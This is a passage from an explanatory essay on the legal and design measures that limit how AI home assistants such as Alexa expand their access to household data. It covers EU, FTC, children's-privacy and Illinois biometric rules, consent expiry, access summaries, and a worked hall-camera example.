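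Another part of the package could matter more for home assistants. Cornelißen explains that the Council would expressly let companies use personal data without consent to develop and run AI systems, on the basis of their "legitimate interest". Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and people could object, but they would have to opt out rather than be asked first. The package might therefore reduce consent fatigue partly by requiring consent for fewer uses of people's data.

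None of this is law yet. Rudl reports that the European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, counted more than 1,000 amendments on privacy alone. Once Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, the Council's version would give countries another 24 months to adopt the rules on device access.

### Changed terms in the United States

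The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The FTC relies mainly on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2004, it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. The FTC called this retroactive change unfair, and Gateway settled. In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of overriding users' existing privacy choices. The settlement required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed.

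In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of people's data could be unfair or deceptive. This position addresses customers' ignorance of such changes. It also addresses their inertia to some extent, because a customer who does nothing should keep the old terms for data the company already has.

FTC enforcement has two weaknesses. First, a company that promised little at the start has few promises to break, so a vague policy leaves it more room to expand access than a specific one. Second, to show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that people can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh the harm. A small expansion of access can easily fall short of that standard, even if the new data reveals a lot when combined with data the company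 already has.

The rules for children are stricter. Under the children's privacy rule, a company that materially changes how it uses a child's data must get new consent from a parent. The FTC's 2025 amendments, which companies had to follow by April 2026, added voiceprints and face templates to the data the rule covers. They also require separate parental consent before a company shares a child's data with others for purposes that aren't integral to the service, such as training AI. Companies can't keep the data indefinitely and must publish how long they will keep it. But the rule protects only children under 13 and generally applies only when a service is aimed at children or the company knows that a user is a child. The FTC's case over Alexa gives Amazon good reason to take the rule seriously, but the rule may still not cover a ten-year-old who talks to the kitchen speaker.

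Illinois's biometric law, the basis of the Alexa voice ID lawsuit, requires more than notice and written permission. Companies must destroy biometric data once its original purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first. They may not sell or otherwise profit from it, even with consent. A 2024 amendment limited the damages when a company repeatedly collects the same person's biometric data in the same way, so that someone can't bring a new claim every time they walk past a camera.

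The law appears to have influenced what companies offer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Ring would not launch Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, all of which restrict face recognition. This protects a courier in Chicago better than a consent form she would never see, but owners in these places lose a feature some would have liked.

American courts often give a company's terms considerable weight. In a lawsuit over Facebook users' voiceprints, a federal judge in California said Meta's terms would be "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*. The remark concerned a motion to dismiss and was not a finding that the users had consented.

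Other decisions limit the effect of a company's terms. In 2007, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a phone company couldn't bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website. In 2024, the same court revived a lawsuit by users of Google's Chrome browser because the lower court should have asked whether a reasonable user reading Google's disclosures would have understood what they allowed. In 2021, it ruled that children recorded by Alexa did not have to take their claims to private arbitration, even though their parents had accepted terms requiring it. Maria could make a similar argument if Amazon relied on terms that only Ben had accepted.

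### Consent that expires and summaries of access

Consent under the GDPR has no fixed expiry date, but Global Compliance News (2020) notes that EU guidance recommends refreshing it from time to time. An expiry date would help users who never revisit their settings, since access would end unless someone renewed it. Android already does something similar by removing permissions from apps that people haven't used for a few months. That works less well for an assistant, because a household may talk to it every day and still have forgotten that it has access to a camera.

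Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, each acceptance expires after a year, the company then asks again, and it must wait four months after each refusal before asking again. People who accept one request in ten will refuse nine times, on average, before they accept. They will spend about 36 months not sharing for every 12 months sharing, so in the long run about a quarter of them will be sharing their data at any moment. If acceptance were permanent, nearly all of them eventually would be.

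People who always want to share would lose little beyond the time it takes to answer once a year. But if every permission expired separately, a household with seven kinds of access would face at least seven requests a year and might start approving them without thinking. The company could combine them into one annual request that lists everything the assistant can access, which would also be the most direct way to address the gradual buildup of permissions.

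The closest tests of such summaries come from phones. In *Your Location Has Been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Hazim Almuhimedi and colleagues gave 23 Android users a tool for managing app permissions, then sent them messages showing how often apps had used their data. Even after a week with the tool, 95% reviewed their permissions in response to the messages, and 58% of those who did so restricted some permissions. This suggests that many had not knowingly accepted the access they were allowing. The study was small and lasted only weeks, so it can't show whether people would pay as much attention to a tenth summary as to the first.

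Khatun and colleagues found much less reaction when they showed device owners ten times as much advertising traffic. The number of times an app has shared your location is easier to interpret than a number of megabytes, and the phone users could immediately change a setting. A summary for Ben should therefore tell him something like "Alexa can tell when someone is awake at night", with a button to stop it, instead of listing seven data categories. But someone would have to choose which combinations to show him, and Amazon, which would know most about them, would have reason to choose the least alarming.

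### Settings, switches and labels

A rule that settings must survive upgrades would have helped people who left Alexa+ and didn't realize that Follow Up Mode was still on. It would also have stopped Amazon from ending local processing for customers who had chosen it, unless Amazon kept the old system running for them. Requiring a company to maintain every old option forever would be unreasonable. A compromise would be to let customers keep the old version, with security updates, for a fixed period, or to refund the device if the company removes a protection they relied on.

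A company could test this effect fairly easily by randomly assigning customers to keep their old settings or move to new defaults during an upgrade. A month later, it could ask both groups what their assistant could do and whether they wanted it to do those things. If many of the customers with new defaults were surprised, the upgrade had changed the assistant's access without their informed agreement.

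With local processing, people don't have to trust a company's promises about data it never receives. But a device that analyzes video locally can still show one member of a household what another is doing, so Maria would gain some privacy from Amazon but no more privacy from Ben.

Physical switches have the advantage that anyone in the room can use them and see their position. In a 2022 online experiment with 261 people, Imtiaz Ahmad and colleagues found that people considered speakers with built-in physical controls more trustworthy and easier to use than designs without them. The experiment measured impressions rather than actual use, however, and Lau and colleagues' 2018 study of owners found that people rarely used their speakers' privacy controls, largely because these didn't fit their needs. Neither using a switch nor unplugging a speaker deletes old recordings.

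Privacy labels on packaging mainly help by telling customers how a device handles their data while they can still choose another product. In 2021, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues tested label information with 1,371 people. Participants saw more risk when they read that the company would sell their data, and were more willing to buy a device that didn't keep or share it. But the purchases were hypothetical, and perceived risk didn't always match willingness to buy. Labels can also become outdated when a product changes. A label on a speaker sold in 2021 might have correctly advertised local processing that ended in 2025.

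### Going beyond consent

*Privacy Nicks*, by Hartzog and colleagues, argues that better procedures won't be enough, because a company can follow all of them and still expand surveillance. Notice, consent and deletion rights set steps for a company to follow, but seldom address whether the surveillance should happen at all. The paper proposes three changes.

The first proposal is to judge surveillance by its effect on groups, not only on the person who agreed to it. Courts would recognize harm to society and stop relying on people's expectations of privacy. This would address the surveillance that accumulates across a whole street of cameras, which no single owner can assess or prevent.

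A second approach is to regulate product design. Legislators could restrict biometric features or require protective defaults, and courts could hold companies responsible for dangerous designs much as they do for defective products. A California law, for example, requires online services likely to attract children to set privacy protections high by default, though companies have challenged it in court.

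The third approach is to ban the most dangerous practices, as some cities have done with police use of face recognition. A ban works even if people have become used to the practice, and it protects people who were never in a position to consent. The authors admit that bans are politically difficult and inflexible. A ban also covers only the practice it names, so outlawing face recognition at front doors would not restrict the use of data from the hall light, the lock and the email, which together revealed Maria's failing memory.

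A duty of loyalty might cover such combinations. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose that companies trusted with people's data should not use it, or design products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Under this duty, Amazon could still combine the records to remind Maria of an appointment, but not to sell her things when she is confused. Daniel Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) makes the related proposal that the law should treat most privacy consent as dubious, so that it gives companies only limited permission and leaves them with duties to the people who agreed.

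The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) doubt that similar duties could work for companies whose profits depend on exploiting personal data, since their directors also owe duties to shareholders. A loyalty rule would also leave judges to decide the best interests of a household whose members disagree. If Ben wants to know whenever Maria leaves her room and she finds this humiliating, it isn't obvious what loyalty requires.

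### Objections

The most common objection is that such rules are paternalistic. If Ben understands a feature and wants it, a ban overrides his judgment for the sake of people who might choose badly. This objection is strong when the data is only his, but much weaker when the feature analyzes visitors' faces, because the law is then protecting the visitors from Ben's choice. It also has little force against protective defaults, which leave him free to turn the feature on.

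Strict rules can also deprive people of useful features. In the illustration of eight access steps, suppose a rule stopped the household after three steps, when it would otherwise have taken all eight. If the hidden harm is real, the rule leaves the household 3.75 better off. If there is no hidden harm, it leaves the household 2.5 worse off. The rule is worth having, on average, only if the chance that the harm is real exceeds 40%. These numbers are invented, but a real regulator faces the same kind of choice, usually without knowing the probability.

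Compliance is also expensive, and Amazon can afford lawyers and a second version of its software more easily than a small light bulb company can. Rules meant to give households more control could therefore leave them with fewer companies to choose from. Exempting small companies would help, but a household's video is just as revealing when a small company holds it.

The hardest practical question may be which baseline to protect. The EDPB favors storing an "absolute minimum" by default, but companies and users can disagree about what an assistant needs. Whatever a household agreed to on the first day is a clearer baseline, but it would change with each generation of products. Someone who bought a speaker in 2018 would start from a few voice commands, while someone who buys one now would start from Alexa+.

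### A lighting assistant that asks for camera history

Suppose Ben's assistant has controlled the hall light for two years. His hall camera, from the same company, saves 60 days of video in case of a burglary. An update would let the assistant search that video to learn when people usually walk through the hall, and turn the light on for them. This could help Maria, who gets up at night and might fall.

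In Europe, the company could ask Ben to turn the feature on, but its contract with him wouldn't be enough to let it use video of Maria without her consent or another legal ground. If it relied on the compatibility test, the result would be uncertain. Both uses involve video of the same hallway, but Ben installed the camera to catch burglars, the video shows people inside their home, and a record of Maria's nights could reveal an illness. The company would need separate consent to also use the video to choose advertisements.

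The other measures would lead to quite different results.

| Measure | What it would require or change | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus, Council version | One-click refusal and a four-month wait, if the request falls under the device rules | Video already on the company's servers may not count |
| FTC position on changed terms | Express consent before using old video, if the company had promised to use it only for security | A vague original promise |
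| Children's privacy rule | Probably nothing for an ordinary hall camera | A grandchild who appears in the video |
| Illinois biometric law | Written permission from each person whose face the software maps | Software that detects movement without mapping faces |
| Terms of use | Ben may be bound if he had clear notice and agreed | Maria, who accepted no terms |
| Expiring consent | Access ends after a year unless renewed | What the company learns before then |
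| Access summary | Ben sees that the assistant can learn when Maria is awake | Maria, unless she receives it too |
| Settings that survive upgrades | The assistant can't search the video until someone allows it | A hurried "yes" to the first request |
| Physical camera shutter | No new video while it is closed | The 60 days already saved |
| Label on the box | Nothing, unless the company updates it online | A feature added after purchase |
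| Duty of loyalty | The company uses the video only in ways that serve the people in it | Disagreement between Ben and Maria |

A ban on face recognition would not stop the feature either, because the assistant only has to detect that someone is in the hall. It doesn't need the video history for that. The GDPR requires companies to collect and use no more personal data than a purpose needs. The camera could detect movement itself and send the light a simple signal, so Maria would get her light without the assistant searching two months of video. The company would also have to delete the signals soon afterward, as the EDPB recommends for completed commands, because a list of the times the light came on would still show how often she was up at night.
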